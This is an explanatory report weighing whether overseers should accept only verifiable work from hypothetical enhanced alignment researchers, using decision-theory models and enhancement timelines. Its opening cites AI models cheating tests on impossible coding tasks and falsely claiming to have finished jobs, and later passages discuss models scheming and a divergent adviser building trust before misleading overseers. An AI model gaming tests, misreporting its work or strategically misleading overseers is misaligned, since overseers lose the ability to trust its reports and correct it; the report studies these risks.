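# Short AI timelines and the cost of refusing strategic advice that cannot be verified

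## Enhanced researchers and the rule of accepting only work that can be checked

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, rather than others it picked up in training. Instead of writing a modern AI model's behaviour line by line, developers train it on enormous amounts of text and reward it for answers and actions that score well. They only partly understand the inner workings of the resulting system. A high score may mean that the model has learned what they wanted, or just that it has learned to get high scores. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites figures from the developers' own tests. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29%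 of samples to have finished the job.

Developers catch this sort of thing because they can still read and follow what their models do. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that fairly simple changes to training had removed much of the misbehaviour that had worried him in the models of early 2025. But his methods rely on people understanding a model's outputs, and he called alignment an unsolved problem for systems too capable for people to understand. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, would be such a system, and one with the wrong aims might leave nobody able to try again.

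### The case for enhancing researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that alignment is solvable in principle but that people are nowhere close to solving it. In an online supplement to the book, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they attribute this more to poor judgment than to a lack of inventiveness. They argue that when people of present-day intelligence believe they have an alignment solution, their belief is poor evidence that they have one. They compare the field to alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from thinking that one knows, but the alchemists reliably fooled themselves. In most sciences, people survive such mistakes, and experiments keep failing until somebody gives up the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a misaligned superintelligence would not leave people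 the chance to correct theirs.

They propose making some people smarter, to produce researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. They hope mainly that these researchers would be well calibrated. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when the ideas do not. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, reaches the same conclusion by a slightly different argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. A problem that allows only one attempt can't be solved by trial and error, so whoever solves it has to do most of the work by thinking beforehand, and he thinks the field is short of the ideas this would take.

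An enhanced researcher is a person who works on AI alignment and whose intelligence is well beyond the present human range, through genetic or other means. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against using AI for this job instead, because an AI able to solve alignment would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could tell whether its proposals were sound. Enhanced people would at least start out with roughly the same motives as other people.

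The two make their proposal on the condition that frontier AI development stops first. They do not expect enhanced researchers to win a six-year race against AI companies, and imagine a large group of them working for years or decades after a shutdown. Adopting the proposal while the companies keep building would be a different and harder plan.

### What the rule admits and what it shuts out

Yudkowsky and Soares see no major problem with enhanced people's values, though they grant that such a group would face ordinary incentive problems and might attempt a power grab. Beren Millidge is much more pessimistic in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025). He argues that humans already scheme and seek status, that power tends to corrupt them, and that nobody can read a person's thoughts or restore a brain to an earlier state, as developers can with a model.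 The worry is value divergence, which means that enhanced researchers want something different enough from what their overseers want to change the advice they give. The overseers are the unenhanced people and institutions who decide what to do with the researchers' work.

One safeguard is a verification-only rule, under which overseers act only on those outputs of enhanced researchers that they can check for themselves, so the researchers' good will hardly matters. A similar rule already governs some AI systems. In 2026 Anthropic built automated alignment researchers, AI agents that each try to fix one fault in a model, such as deception or a weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards). The company chose faults for which it could test fixes with an objective benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment.

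A computer-checked proof is the clearest example of work the rule accepts. Suppose an enhanced researcher proves that, under stated assumptions, a monitoring scheme can never miss more than a certain share of forbidden actions, and writes the proof in a formal language. A program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Overseers don't have to trust the researcher or follow the reasoning. The philosophers Duede and Davey make a similar argument about AI. They argue that people can gain mathematical knowledge from a completely opaque machine, as long as its proofs are verified by a proof checker that automates human forms of checking. The same argument applies to a researcher much cleverer than the overseers.

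Code is nearly as easy to check. If the researcher hands over a program for spotting deceptive answers, overseers can run it on transcripts they have labelled themselves and hidden from the researcher. An experiment takes more work to check, but other people can repeat it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who gave language models extra training on insecure computer code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Any laboratory with a language model and some insecure code can repeat the training and see whether the same thing happens.

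Now suppose the same researcher recommends that companies stop training larger models for a year because the current ways of detecting deception are about to fail. The researcher might also advise that a finished model is safe enough to release, or that a research programme with two hundred staff will never work and should close. The researcher may have excellent reasons and may be able to explain most of them, but no proof checker or test suite can verify the advice. Each recommendation is a strategic judgment, meaning a view on what to do that rests on weighing considerations rather than on a checkable result. Overseers who follow the rule must decide without such advice.

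The rule of accepting only work that can be checked is in tension with the reason for wanting enhanced researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares want them because ordinary people misjudge alignment solutions, yet the rule relies on ordinary people to judge every solution. Overseers would reject a real solution they couldn't recognise, along with the false ones. How much good work the rule excludes depends on how often work is easier to check than to produce. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many of the tasks that matter, including alignment research. If that were true of every task, overseers could check whatever the enhanced researchers found, and the rule would exclude very little good work. It is clearly true of formal proofs, but it is far from clear that it is true of a recommendation to pause.

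### Why the line is one of degree

Most research lies between the proof and the recommendation. Leike proposed in 2024 placing tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues build on his distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they do over what a research paper implies.

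A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses without difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. Their examples include steering a body of research, which covers the decision to drop a programme, and producing a safety assessment, which draws on many pieces of evidence to judge how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm. A decision to release a model relies on such an assessment.

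Checking the evidence piece by piece does not solve this problem, as Bowkis and colleagues explain with the case of ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers start at even odds and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of honesty rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But all ten may rely on a single assumption about how models behave, so that together they provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the probability of scheming is 33%. Overseers could verify every paper in full and still not know which figure to believe.

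Work that looks objective also depends on fuzzy judgment. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, produces a count of failures, but that count depends on someone's choices about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read the transcripts. A reader who commented on *Alignment is not solved* argued that such choices run through an entire research project, so nobody can check them separately. Even a formal proof leaves open whether the theorem is the one that matters. An overseer who refused every output that involved an unchecked judgment would therefore refuse almost everything. In practice the rule needs a threshold, and setting it is itself a strategic judgment.

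Carlsmith offers a more graduated scale, based on how people evaluate a piece of work:

- In what he calls "number go up" research, the evaluator looks at whether a quantitative measure has improved. The measure might be a model's error in predicting internet text, or how often it exploits loopholes in its tasks.
- In normal science, the evaluator considers whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Carlsmith counts mathematics here too, since its methods of checking are strong.
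- In conceptual research, neither experiment nor formal proof helps much, and the evaluator has to rely on thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he also puts overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) in this group.

Carlsmith classifies research by how it can be evaluated, not by the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not class it as conceptual research, because other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A verification-only rule would therefore have accepted relativity. It would also readily accept measurable progress, accept normal science after some argument about interpretation, and reject most conceptual work. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record of judging conceptual work, which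 supports the overseers' caution about being talked into things but gives them just as much reason to doubt the conclusions they would reach by themselves.

Leike's 2026 essay makes the best case that the rule gives up little. He points out that several areas of alignment research already have usable measures of progress, and that decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small fraction of his field's time. He also admits that his team made little headway on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. He is probably right about the time, but hours are a poor measure of what is at stake, because a decision to release a model may take one afternoon and a mistake in it can undo years of careful measurement.

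### When the evidence comes too late

Carlsmith counts research as conceptual if no test can inform people's evaluation of it by the time they have to make one, so a claim's classification can change over time. Discussions of deceptive AI, for example, were largely theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to test some of the hypotheses. An overseer who can wait will sometimes be able to check a strategic judgment that could not be checked at first.

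Whether waiting helps depends on the decision window and the evidence lag. The decision window is the time between when a question arises and when a lack of an answer decides it by default. If a company finishes a model on 1 March and will release it on 1 April unless somebody objects, the window is a month. The evidence lag is the time needed to produce evidence on the question that overseers can check. Running an existing benchmark may take hours, while finding out whether a research programme will produce useful results can take years.

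Science has often coped with long delays in correcting its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The delay did little harm because the mistake had no effect on how light behaved. A mistaken belief that an AI system is safe could do harm if the system goes into use before researchers correct it.

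Some questions may be impossible to settle safely before a decision is due. Charlie Griffin, in a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), calls tasks of this kind "unsafe to verify". For example, directly testing whether a powerful model would abuse an opportunity to do serious harm means giving it that opportunity. Overseers have to rely instead on indirect evidence, such as the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how far to trust it.

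The rule exists because of a fear of value divergence, which would also take a long time to test. Millidge points out that an experiment on how genetically enhanced people turn out would take about 20 years from its start to the final measurements, so overseers would have to rely on their judgment about divergence for a long time.

As long as the evidence lag is shorter than the decision window, the verification-only rule only delays action, because overseers can wait, check and then act. When the lag is longer, refusing the advice means that existing plans go ahead: the model is released, the training run continues or the research programme keeps its staff. Short timelines, on which AI is expected to exceed human experts at nearly all cognitive work within a few years, make this more likely by shrinking the decision windows. Faster AI may also shorten some lags by running experiments at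 computer speed, but it cannot make a dangerous test safe to run. When the evidence would come too late, overseers have to weigh what they lose by refusing advice against the risk of following people whose values may differ from their own.

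## When refusing advice costs more than the risk of following it

Overseers who refuse strategic advice still have to make decisions, and some of those decisions will be wrong. Whether following the advice would be better depends on how often the overseers would be wrong without it, how much better the advisers' judgment is, and how likely the advisers are to have different goals from theirs. A small model can combine these quantities. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are made up for illustration.

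### The break-even probability

Suppose that overseers must choose between two options, such as releasing a model and holding it back, and that one of them is right by the overseers' own values. Without advice, they choose correctly with probability p. An enhanced researcher who shares their values recommends the right option with probability q, and one whose values diverge recommends it with probability r. Let d be the probability that their adviser is divergent. The unit of harm is one wrong decision, and K is the average harm from following a divergent adviser beyond the wrong decisions themselves. For instance, such an adviser might use the overseers' trust to gain control of a laboratory's computers.

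Overseers who refuse the advice are right with probability p. If they follow it, they have a 1 − d chance of a well-meaning adviser, who is right with probability q, and a d chance of a divergent one, who is right with probability r and does extra harm K. The expected result of following is therefore

(1 − d)q + d(r − K) = q − d(q − r + K).

Following beats refusing when this is greater than p, which rearranges to

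d < (q − p) / (q − r + K).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the probability of value divergence at which following the advice and refusing it have the same expected result. The numerator is what the overseers gain from good advice, and the denominator is how much worse off they are with a divergent adviser than with a well-meaning one.

If p = 0.6, q = 0.8, r = 0.3 and K = 0, the break-even probability of divergence is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. If the overseers put the chance of divergence at 20%, they can expect to be right 70% of the time by following the advice and 60% of the time by refusing it.

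Overseers can accept a 40% chance that their adviser is divergent only because, with K at zero, bad advice does no more harm than an ordinary mistake. That tolerance is high, since r = 0.3 already describes a fairly hostile adviser. Suppose a divergent adviser can tell which option is right for the overseers 80% of the time, just like a well-meaning one. On one decision in six their interests coincide, and the adviser is honest. On the other five, the adviser deliberately recommends what looks like the worse option and is accidentally helpful 20% of the time. This gives r = 1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 0.3. A milder divergence might leave r at 0.6, as good as the overseers' own judgment, and then they would lose nothing on average by following even an adviser they knew to be divergent.

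The result is also sensitive to the adviser's advantage. If q is 0.65 instead of 0.8, the break-even probability drops to 14%. An adviser who is much cleverer than the overseers does not necessarily have a large q, since some strategic questions may be nearly as hard for an enhanced researcher as for anyone else.

The expected 70% is an average over the advisers the overseers might have, so it is a poor forecast of how a series of decisions will go. If the same group advises on a hundred decisions, the overseers will probably get about eighty or about thirty right, because the group either shares their values or doesn't. They might survive twenty mistakes but not seventy, in which case K should include the harm from so many failures together.

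### Less time to wait and less time to recover

Overseers may also be able to wait. Suppose that a few months of tests would raise their accuracy to 0.78, and that the delay does as much harm as 0.01 of a wrong decision. Refusing the advice and waiting is then worth 0.77, and the break-even probability falls to 0.03 / 0.5, or 6%. The overseers would have little reason to take a chance on the adviser's values, because their own judgment would be almost as accurate as the adviser's.

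For overseers who put the chance of divergence at 10%, the expected value of following the advice is 0.75. That is worse than waiting but much better than deciding now on their own, so they should wait if they can and otherwise follow the advice. This is the strongest argument from short timelines against a verification-only rule.

However, the same shortage of time makes bad advice more dangerous. Overseers who follow a recommendation in January and discover in June that it was bad may be able to reverse the policy, dismiss the adviser and repair most of the damage, but only if the situation hasn't changed much. If AI capabilities are advancing quickly, the model they wrongly released may have built its successor by then, or the adviser may have become too powerful to dismiss. Suppose that K is 3, so that following a divergent adviser does as much extra harm as three more wrong decisions.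 With no time to wait, the break-even probability is 0.2 / 3.5, again about 6%. The overseers with a 10% doubt should now refuse, because following the advice is worth only 0.45 to them.

Break-even probabilities for the four combinations are:

| | Overseers can wait for evidence | Overseers must decide now |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent adviser does no extra harm (K = 0) | 6% | 40% |
| Divergent adviser does extra harm (K = 3) | 0.9% | 6% |

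Overseers are plausibly in the top left cell if timelines are long, with time to gather evidence and undo mistakes, and in the bottom right if timelines are short. The break-even probability is almost the same in both cells, so timeline pressure alone does not settle whether they should follow the advice. With these numbers, short timelines favour following it if K is below about 2.8 and refusing it if K is higher. Two people who agree that AI is three years away could still disagree about the rule, because one worries more about deciding without enough evidence and the other about being unable to recover.

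K also depends on what the adviser recommends. An unnecessary one-month pause may do little harm beyond the month lost, but once the public has copied a model's files, nobody can recall it. Overseers could therefore reasonably follow an adviser's recommendation to pause briefly and refuse the same adviser's recommendation to release a model, without changing their minds about the adviser's values.

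*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. When a matter is urgent, a boss with no time to examine a subordinate's proposal will often approve it, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority. A verification-only rule is meant to prevent this.

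In their model of urgent decisions, the boss can investigate a proposed project before approving it, but loses some of its benefits for as long as the investigation lasts. Let α be the proposal's expected benefit as a share of what the boss's ideal project would bring, h the chance per month of discovering the ideal project, and T the number of months before both projects become obsolete. Ignoring interest, the boss should approve at once if

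α / (1 − α) ≥ hT.

If α is 0.6 and h is 10% a month (invented figures), the left side is 1.5, so the boss should approve without checking if the project has 15 months or less to run. If it has 60 months to run and the monthly chance of success stays the same, the boss should investigate for up to 45 months. Aghion and Tirole write that a principal is "more likely to rubber-stamp, the more urgent the decision."

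Aghion and Tirole's result relies on α being positive, which means that the boss expects the subordinate's favourite project to be better than no project. A footnote acknowledges that α might sometimes be very negative, and gives this as a reason why a boss might not hand over formal authority. This reason applies to an adviser who could help release an unsafe system. Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the boss can stop the project later at some expense. The boss accepts small losses and steps in to prevent big ones. Overseers could treat an enhanced researcher the same way if they had time to see the losses coming, but they may not have that time if timelines are short.

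### Why irreversible choices make evidence more valuable

The value of information is the expected result of learning something first and then picking the best option, minus the expected result of picking the best option on present knowledge. Free information never has negative value to a single decision-maker, who can ignore it, and it has positive value only if some possible finding would change the choice. In the example above, the tests raised the overseers' accuracy from 0.6 to 0.78, so the information was worth 0.18 of a decision, and they gave up 0.01 to get it.

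Information is worth waiting for mainly when acting now would close off a choice. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) developed this idea for environmental decisions. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later gave a simple version, in which a landowner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner learns what the land is worth in its natural state only at the start of the second period.

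Suppose developing a piece of land brings 1 in the first period and 5 in the second. Preserving it brings nothing in the first period and either 8 or 0 in the second, with equal probability, for an average of 4. Developing at once is worth 6. An owner who treats the average as certain would expect to develop in the second period anyway, because 5 is more than 4. Preserving the land now therefore seems to be worth only 5, so this owner develops immediately.

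But the owner can preserve the land for one period, find out whether it is worth 8 or 0, and then keep it natural if it is worth 8 or develop it if it is worth 0. The expected result is half of 8 plus half of 5, or 6.5, which beats developing at once. It is also 1.5 more than the owner could expect from choosing the second-period use without knowing the land's value. Fisher calls this 1.5 the option value of preservation. It exists because development is permanent. If the owner could restore the land for free, the best plan would be to develop now, collect the 1, and still choose freely in the second period, for a total of 7.5.

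Henry used the example of a ring motorway through the public forests around Paris to show that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned the idea into a rule that investors should commit to an irreversible project only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails for decision-makers who are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

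These results are sometimes a good argument for a verification-only rule. If a company has finished a model and can keep it on its own servers, overseers who refuse an adviser's recommendation to release it keep the choice open while they collect evidence, like the owner in Fisher's example who leaves the land undeveloped. But that owner can prevent any development. When existing plans go ahead by default, or a competitor will release a similar model anyway, refusing advice is more like letting builders onto the land because nobody has proved that it is valuable.

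The argument from irreversibility therefore supports whichever action leaves more choices for later, and sometimes an enhanced researcher recommends that action. Overseers have least reason to refuse advice to take a step that they can easily undo and that gives them time to gather evidence. They can reverse the step if the adviser is wrong, and if the adviser is right they gain the option of waiting, which was worth 0.17 of a decision in the example above.

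### Why biased advisers give vague advice

The break-even model treats advice as a recommendation that overseers either obey or ignore. In practice they could listen to it, allow for the adviser's motives and then decide for themselves. An intelligent adviser will anticipate this and choose its words accordingly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when an expert with somewhat different preferences sends a message to a decision-maker. The usual version of their theory concerns "cheap talk", which means messages, such as strategic judgments, that have no direct effect on either side's payoff and that the listener cannot verify.

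Suppose AI companies have agreed to pause development, and the right length for the pause is anywhere from 0 to 20 months, with every length equally likely. An enhanced researcher knows the right length, but the overseers don't. The researcher always wants a pause two months longer than the overseers would want if they knew the facts. Everyone knows about this bias.

The researcher cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the overseers took figures at face value, a researcher who knew that 10 months was right would say 12. If they subtracted two months from whatever they heard, the researcher would say 14. Each correction gives the researcher a reason to exaggerate further. A rough statement remains believable, because when the possible answers are far apart, exaggerating is risky for the researcher too.

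In this case there can be only two informative messages, "less than six months" and "more than six months". If the overseers hear "less", they pause for 3 months, the middle of the range from 0 to 6. If they hear "more", they pause for 13. A researcher who knows that the right pause is exactly 6 months would like 8, which is equally far from 3 and 13. A researcher who knows that the right figure is lower than 6 prefers the 3-month pause, and one who knows it is higher prefers the 13-month pause, so nobody has a reason to lie. But the overseers learn very little, even though the researcher knows the right figure.

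Economists usually put the unknown quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the researcher's bias is 0.1. As the bias grows, the expert can convey less. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest number of distinct messages as seven for a bias of 0.01, four for 0.04, three for 0.08 and two for 0.12. The expert's words convey nothing once the bias reaches 0.25 (five months in the example).

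### When handing over the decision is better

Overseers could avoid the vagueness by promising to do whatever the researcher decides. The researcher would then have no reason to exaggerate and would use everything he or she knows, and the pause would always be exactly two months too long. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this kind of delegation with hearing advice and then deciding. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) summarises Dessein's result for the standard case, in which every value is equally likely, as showing that delegation is better whenever advice would convey any information.

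The standard case measures loss by the square of the error, so an error of four months is four times as bad as an error of two. For a bias of 0.1, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, calculate an expected loss of 0.0308 for the listener. Handing over the decision gives a loss of 0.01, the square of the bias, and deciding with no information gives a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. In the pause example, these correspond to typical errors of 3.5 months for listening, 2 for handing over and 5.8 for deciding alone. Kolotilin and colleagues describe a trade-off between loss of information and loss of control. Handing over the decision avoids the loss of information but gives up the control that overseers keep when they listen.

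Handing over therefore beats deciding uninformed if the square of the bias is less than 1/12, that is, if the bias is below about 0.29. Suppose the overseers wait for evidence that halves the range of possible answers, so that they know, say, that the right pause is between 5 and 15 months. Their expected loss from deciding alone falls to a quarter of what it was, and the largest bias they should accept halves to about 0.14, or from 5.8 months to 2.9. The same effect lowered the break-even probability from 40% to 6% in a model built on quite different assumptions.

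The exact threshold depends on how errors translate into losses. Squared loss favors delegation because it weights occasional large errors more heavily than constant small ones. If the loss instead equals the size of the error, the average loss from deciding alone is 0.25, and the threshold falls modestly, from 0.29 to 0.25. It still halves when the range halves.

Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. His model therefore gives overseers reason to doubt that a veto is harmless when the adviser's bias is mild. With enhanced researchers, however, the main fear is an extreme conflict, and in that case his result no longer counts against the veto.

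Real advisers may be more forthcoming than the theory implies. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the expert's position and logged nearly 40,000 messages. Most of the models announced the true value plus their own bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. On a measure where 1 means full disclosure, the models that reliably followed the instructions averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 across the four biases, while the theory allows at most 0.18 to 0.53, depending on the bias. People in laboratory experiments also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

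This is encouraging for overseers who want to listen, but it may not carry over to enhanced researchers. When given a hint about how many intervals to use, the more capable reasoning models stated the strategically correct interval in anywhere from 20% to 99% of their messages. They could be strategically vague, then, but mostly weren't unprompted. An enhanced researcher with strong views about the future of AI might be. The experimenters could also learn how to interpret the messages by comparing them with the true values, whereas overseers deciding how long to pause have no list of past pauses and their correct lengths.

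### An unknown chance of divergence

Dessein, and Aghion and Tirole, assume in their models of delegation that the decision-maker knows how far the adviser's preferences differ. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes this assumption and analyses delegation to an AI system when both its values and its accuracy are uncertain. It proves that willingness to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. For a particular kind of decision, though, a large enough advantage in accuracy can justify delegating to an agent with significantly different values. The same reasoning applies to human advisers, and it counts against treating trust in enhanced researchers as all or nothing.

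Suppose the researcher in the pause example has probability d of wanting a pause ten months too long, and is otherwise unbiased. Handing over the decision then has an expected loss of 100d in squared months, against about 33 for deciding alone, so overseers should hand it over if d is below 33%. If evidence has already halved the range, the limit is 8%. If the possible bias is twenty months, the two limits fall to 8% and 2%. Overseers therefore need some idea of how bad a divergent adviser would be, as well as how likely their adviser is to be divergent.

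Nobody has a reliable estimate of d for people who don't yet exist, but in a single decision the expected result depends only on the average of the values that overseers consider possible. If they think d is equally likely to be 2% or 78%, they should act as if it were 40%, and in the original example they would be indifferent between following and refusing. Finding out which figure is right would raise their expected accuracy from 0.6 to 0.695, because they could follow the advice if d is 2% and refuse it if d is 78%. But tests of enhanced people's values would probably take too long.

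Averages also hide intermediate cases. *Friend or Foe (2025)* models the use of an AI system to decide which patients to treat. It considers only complete alignment and complete misalignment, and leaves partial alignment and repeated dealings to later work. The break-even model has the same limitation. A real adviser might give reliable advice about experiments but self-serving advice about who should run the laboratory.

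Its most artificial assumption is that overseers must either follow advice or refuse it, when they could also weigh it against their own judgment. If d is 20% in the original example, the adviser is right 70% of the time on average. Say the overseers are 60% confident that they should release a model, and the adviser tells them to hold it back. If the two judgments err independently, the odds in favour of holding back are (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.7 / 0.3), or about 1.6 to 1, and the overseers should change their minds. If they had started 80% confident in a release, they should still go ahead, but with 63% confidence.

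By this calculation, advice has some value even when d is above the break-even model's 40% threshold for refusing it. If d is 50%, the adviser is right 55% of the time, which is too unreliable to obey but enough to tip a close decision. The advice becomes worthless only when d reaches 60% and the adviser is right half the time. A rule that excludes all unverifiable advice discards this information, although it also protects overseers from any extra harm that might come from listening.

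People find it difficult to weigh advice correctly, however. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents (2026)* summarises earlier experiments in which listeners sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little. Knowing which way an adviser might be biased can help. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener is unsure whether the expert is biased upwards, but an unbiased expert can still reveal the exact value when it is low enough. If overseers suspect that an enhanced researcher wants long pauses, they can put more trust in a recommendation for a short one.

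A divergent adviser who understands how the overseers discount advice can exploit their method. The calculation treats r as a fixed number, but the adviser could give excellent advice on minor questions until the overseers raised their estimate of its reliability, then mislead them on the decision that matters most. The overseers would then be most confident in the advice when r was lowest.

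## Whether enhanced researchers would exist before the decisions are made

The break-even comparison assumes that overseers have an enhanced researcher to ask. As of December 2026, no such researcher exists, and the best-understood ways of producing one begin with an embryo. If AI reaches the critical stage before any enhanced adviser has grown up, a rule against following such advisers has no downside. The dispute over the rule therefore depends on the timelines for both enhancement and AI.

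### Genetic methods

Benson-Tilsen's target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) is many people who are seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability, a level that he says one person in a trillion would reach by chance. On the usual IQ scale, that would be a score of about 205, well beyond what any test can measure.

Parents can already choose embryos partly by predicted intelligence. Nucleus Genomics, a fertility start-up, says it can predict an embryo's intelligence, as CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). The company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), though outside organisations question the model's accuracy. Even if the projection is right, choosing one of ten embryos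 would gain less than one standard deviation in IQ.

Going further would require selecting over many generations in a dish. Technicians would grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, combine them, keep the cells with the best genetic scores and repeat the process. Scientists have made eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice but not yet in humans.

The gain depends on how well the scores predict intelligence. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12). Raising that score by ten standard deviations would then raise expected IQ by about three and a half standard deviations, or about 50 points. That is half his target, and the rest would have to come from better scores or unusually able parents. This estimate also assumes that genetic effects measured in ordinary people still add up far outside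 the ordinary range, which nobody has tested.

He thinks the main obstacle is the epigenomic state of the cells, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. An embryo with the wrong marks does not develop normally, and nobody knows how to set them reliably in cells that have gone through this process.

Editing embryos directly would reduce the need for selection, but it is at an early stage. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is still testing its technology on cells (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). It is trying to repair genes that cause disease, whereas intelligence depends on many variants, each with a small effect. Nobody can yet reliably make large numbers of edits in one cell.

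In November 2025 Millidge estimated that genetic methods would take 15 to 30 years to deploy at scale, and that the resulting children would need at least 20 more years to start contributing to science. Allowing some years for the work itself, he put the total at 40 to 50 years, or roughly 2065 to 2075.

He had in mind an industrial programme with artificial wombs and perhaps ten million births a year. Alignment research needs far fewer people, so a small first group could come sooner. Benson-Tilsen has suggested that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. The children would need another 15 to 20 years to grow up, so the first researchers would be 20 to 30 years away. Nobody is spending money on that scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, planned to give $2–4 million for human enhancement in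 its 2026 round, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026).

### Methods for adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that some methods of doing this could in theory be much faster. None of these methods has a clear path to working.

One possibility is to edit genes in an adult's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, because editing tools damage DNA, many cells would not be edited, and some of the relevant genes act only earlier in life. A researcher already four standard deviations above average (about one person in 30,000) might in principle reach Benson-Tilsen's target this way. But such a person probably already carries many of the helpful variants, so editing would add less.

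Current brain implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks they would probably need over a million to have a major effect on problem-solving. Each tenfold increase may take several years of research, and today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people's brains might need far fewer connections, but it is unclear whether the pair would solve problems much better than two people talking.

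Brain emulation would copy a scanned brain into software. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview pointed to a prediction market that gave it a 48% chance of happening by 2039. This is weak evidence because, as another commenter replied, traders on such markets have strong reasons to prefer bets that pay off soon. Benson-Tilsen expects emulation to take longer than genetic methods and thinks it is much more dangerous. A partial success might itself be a major advance in AI, and an emulated mind would be more likely than a modified person to end up with distorted values.

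Researchers are still working out which methods to try in adults. *Overview of some biotech-based adult intelligence amplification approaches* (2025) discusses which biological changes might turn an adult into a genius, but not how to make them. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen expects progress to be slow because somebody testing a treatment on an adult might wait a year for one data point, whereas geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive. He also thinks animals are little help except for testing safety, because no good measure of their intelligence carries over to people. He expects adult methods to take decades too, unless there is an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

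### What the AI forecasts measure

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who now runs research at the alignment organisation Resolution, gives one of the shortest forecasts. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said his modal expectation is superintelligence within two or three years. A mode is the single most likely outcome, so he may still think superintelligence will probably take longer. He is mainly unsure whether AI will become good at fuzzy tasks, not only those with checkable answers. He expects companies to close most of that gap by collecting more data on tasks that are progressively harder to check.

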